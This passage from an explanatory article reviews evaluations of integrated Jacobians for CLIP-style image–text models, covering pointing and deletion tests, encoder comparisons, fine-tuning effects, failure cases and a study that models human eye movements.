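Integrated Jacobians did best on images by a wide margin, while InteractionLIME did best on both caption tests. Moeller and colleagues suspect that InteractionLIME had enough samples to estimate the effects of a caption's few tokens but not of an image's many patches. On OpenAI's model, the two methods were almost level on captions. Integrated Jacobians did slightly better, with areas of 1.06 against 1.07 for deletion and 1.06 against 1.04 for insertion.

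On both models, Interaction-CAM and both versions of direct multiplication did worse than a random order at patch deletion, even though Interaction-CAM had come second in the pointing test.

These tests have the general problems of deletion tests, such as producing images unlike those the model was trained on. They also rank the features of only one input at a time, so they can't confirm that a method has paired each patch with the right word.

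### Agreement with boxes and fidelity to the model

The pointing test measures agreement with human annotators, which is different from fidelity to the model. A high score is good evidence that the model uses the object and that the method detects this. But if the model relies on the surroundings, as in the earlier butterfly example, a faithful heatmap can fall outside the box, so a low score does not necessarily mean the method failed.

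In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues used a different pointing test that avoids part of this problem. They combined four photographs into a grid and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects. The correct region for each word was the whole photograph, so credit for an object's surroundings also counted as correct. The score is the share of total absolute credit that is positive for matching word–photograph pairs or negative for mismatched ones. Random attributions score 0.25.

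Integrated Jacobians scored 0.92 on a CLIP model with 7 × 7 patches when there were four named objects. The researchers' own method, weighted Banzhaf interactions, scored at most 0.85, and a single-input method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.28. With only one named object, the Banzhaf method did better, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.73 for integrated Jacobians.

The ranking changed when the same researchers tested fidelity by hiding parts of the inputs, as described earlier. On 1,000 COCO pairs, the rank correlation between the model's scores and those implied by integrated Jacobians was only about 0.5. The method also did poorly when they deleted or inserted patches and words together.

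Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the attribution matrix leaves out the effects of single features and the interactions within each input, which their own method includes. The comparison also favors their method because it fits its entries to scores for randomly masked inputs, which is what the test measures. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 is a reason not to use the matrix to predict the score of an altered pair.

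The method's success also depends on the encoder. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, repeated the grid test on newer models:

| Encoder | One object | Two objects | Four objects | Best other method, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-L/16 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
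| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The best competitors were all "meta-attributions", which the 2026 paper introduced. A meta-attribution starts from a method that produces a single heatmap for the image, such as Grad-ECLIP. It removes the caption's words in different combinations and uses the Shapley value to measure how much each word changes the heatmap. When the caption has only a few words, this takes much less time than integrated Jacobians.

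Integrated Jacobians did far worse on both SigLIP-2 models than on CLIP, so good results on CLIP don't guarantee good results on other dual encoders. SigLIP-2 forms its image embedding with an extra attention step that pools all the patches, whereas CLIP reads it from one special position. This difference may contribute to the drop, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) also uses a rival method, applying Banzhaf interactions to BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder for biomedical images and text.

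### Matching and mismatched objects

To see how CLIP treats mismatches, Moeller and colleagues selected Coco images with two different objects, both named in the caption. The credit between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The credit between one object's name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on Coco.

The researchers conclude that CLIP models can actively penalise mismatches. Negative entries alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they can also arise without a contradiction, as in the earlier example of a sentence compared with itself. The difference between the two conditions is more convincing, since matching pairs were positive almost every time and mismatched pairs at most 34.4% of the time.

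In another experiment, the researchers replaced one object in a correct caption with another plausible one, such as changing "a dog on a sofa" to "a cat on a sofa". They did this by hand for 100 COCO pairs and automatically for HNC. They then compared the credit between the original word and the object's box with the credit between the new word and the same box.

| Dataset | Similarity score fell | Credit for the object's box fell |
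|---|---|---|
| Coco | 95.2% of pairs | 95.2% of pairs |
| HNC | 89.1% of pairs | 74.1% of pairs |

This test is better than deletion in one respect, since both captions are ordinary sentences and the image stays intact. It also checks where the credit decreases. Completeness usually requires the matrix entries to add up to less when the score falls, but the reduction could appear anywhere. On Coco, it nearly always appeared at the object that the caption now misnamed. On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of pairs but the relevant credit fell in only 74.1%, so in at least 15% of pairs the score fell without any reduction at that object.

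### What fine-tuning changes

The open models did much worse than OpenAI's model in the pointing test. Moeller and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on Coco's training images and captions for five passes. They kept CLIP's usual training objective and did not show the models any boxes. The table gives the percentage of cases on Coco in which the top patch was inside the box:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
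|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 |

In one example, the original LAION model gave a surfboard negative credit for the word "surfboard", while the fine-tuned model located it correctly. The researchers infer that CLIP models generalise less well than their huge training sets might suggest, and need to be trained directly on some kinds of object.

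The improvement also helps validate the method. The boxes and the attribution method stayed the same, so the higher scores must come from changes in the models. But fine-tuning can also change how a model scores the black image and the padding used as reference inputs, and the study doesn't measure how much this affects the heatmaps.

Results varied widely between kinds of object. In the original LAION model, an average of 92% of the positive credit for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". The share was also high for bears and elephants, and low for mobile phones and baseball bats. Size probably explains part of this pattern, because a large animal fills more of the picture than a phone and would receive more credit even by chance. Size can't explain the gains from fine-tuning, which were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks.

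### Where the heatmaps miss the object

Moeller and colleagues also inspected cases in which less than 20% of the positive credit fell inside the box. They found about 200 on Coco for each of three models, and sorted them into five groups:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- credit that spills slightly over the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden
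- objects that the model confuses with something else
- difficult or unusual scenes.

Scenes with objects that usually appear together accounted for about half of the failures in all three models. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training rarely requires a model to tell such objects apart. If nearly every training image of a sink also shows a mirror, a model can match the word "sink" with either one and still choose the right caption. They propose adding training examples, possibly synthetic ones, that break up these combinations.

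By this account, many of the misplaced heatmaps correctly describe a model that relies on context. One could test this by removing the sink from a bathroom picture and checking whether the caption's score falls less than expected for a model that relies on the area inside the sink's box.

Faults can also involve text in the image. In one example, Baniecki and colleagues used their own method to find that a model linked the word "doll" most strongly to a patch showing the word "dollar". The model gave a correct caption a high score partly for the wrong reason.

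### Predicting where people look

In August 2026, Shankar and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to model human eye movements. Their materials came from a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, in which people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. One scene shows a boy with a cake, a toy train, a ball and another object. When people heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing the word "cake". After "The boy will move", they had no such preference, since he could move any of the objects.

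The new study used all 18 images from that experiment, each with two sentences that differed only in the verb. The researchers computed one attribution matrix for each pairing of an image with a full sentence. For each point in the sentence, they summed the rows for the words up to that point, discarded negative values and rescaled the rest as described earlier. They then measured how much more credit the target object received than the other objects received on average.

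The table shows how much the restrictive verb ("eat") increased this preference compared with the neutral verb ("move"):

| Model | Before the object is named | When the object is named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 | −0.007 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 0.318 | −0.034 |
| All four models together | 0.267 | 0.033 |

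Every model showed a statistically significant effect before the noun, and none showed one at the noun. The change between the two positions was −0.235 for all four models together, which was significant, although only one model showed a significant change on its own. CLIP models thus reproduce the main pattern in the 1999 data without any training on eye movements or next-word prediction. The study did not try to match the timing or frequency of individual glances.

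Two comparison conditions help show where the effect comes from. The first used a program that predicts which objects stand out visually. It can't produce a difference between the verbs because it ignores the sentence. The second used only CLIP's text encoder to compare the sentence so far with a label for each object. It showed a small, non-significant tendency in the expected direction (p = 0.081). The researchers conclude that the text encoder contains some information about what people eat, but the effect becomes clear only when the model connects that information to the picture.

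The result depends heavily on how the researchers processed the attributions. Setting negative values to zero gave a significant effect before the noun in all four models. Shifting all values upwards so that the lowest became zero did so in three of the models, and a softmax, another common way of rescaling, did so in two. The raw attributions showed no significant effect in any model. The researchers also excluded a fifth model because the target's attribution was negative as soon as the verb appeared. They regard this as a fault in the model or the software, but excluding the model makes the remaining results look more consistent.

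Another concern is that later words may affect the attributions for earlier ones. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector for "eat" contains no information about "cake". But the attribution for "eat" also depends on how the encoder combines all the words, including "cake", into the final embedding. Both sentences end with the same noun, so "cake" alone can't cause the difference between the verbs, but its combination with "eat" could contribute. Running the encoder on only "The boy will eat" would rule this out.

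The best-performing model failed to anticipate the target in two notable cases. For "The woman will bathe", it favoured the woman over the baby, a reasonable reading because "bathe" without an object usually means to bathe oneself. For "The chef will slice", it never identified the fish, even after the sentence mentioned it.

Shankar and colleagues also point out that the model may associate "eat" with "cake" because the two often occur together in its training data, without using the rest of the sentence. The 1999 experiment can't rule this out for people either, because it varied only the verb. The researchers suggest showing two edible objects, one strongly associated with "eat" and one weakly, or keeping the verb and changing who performs the action.
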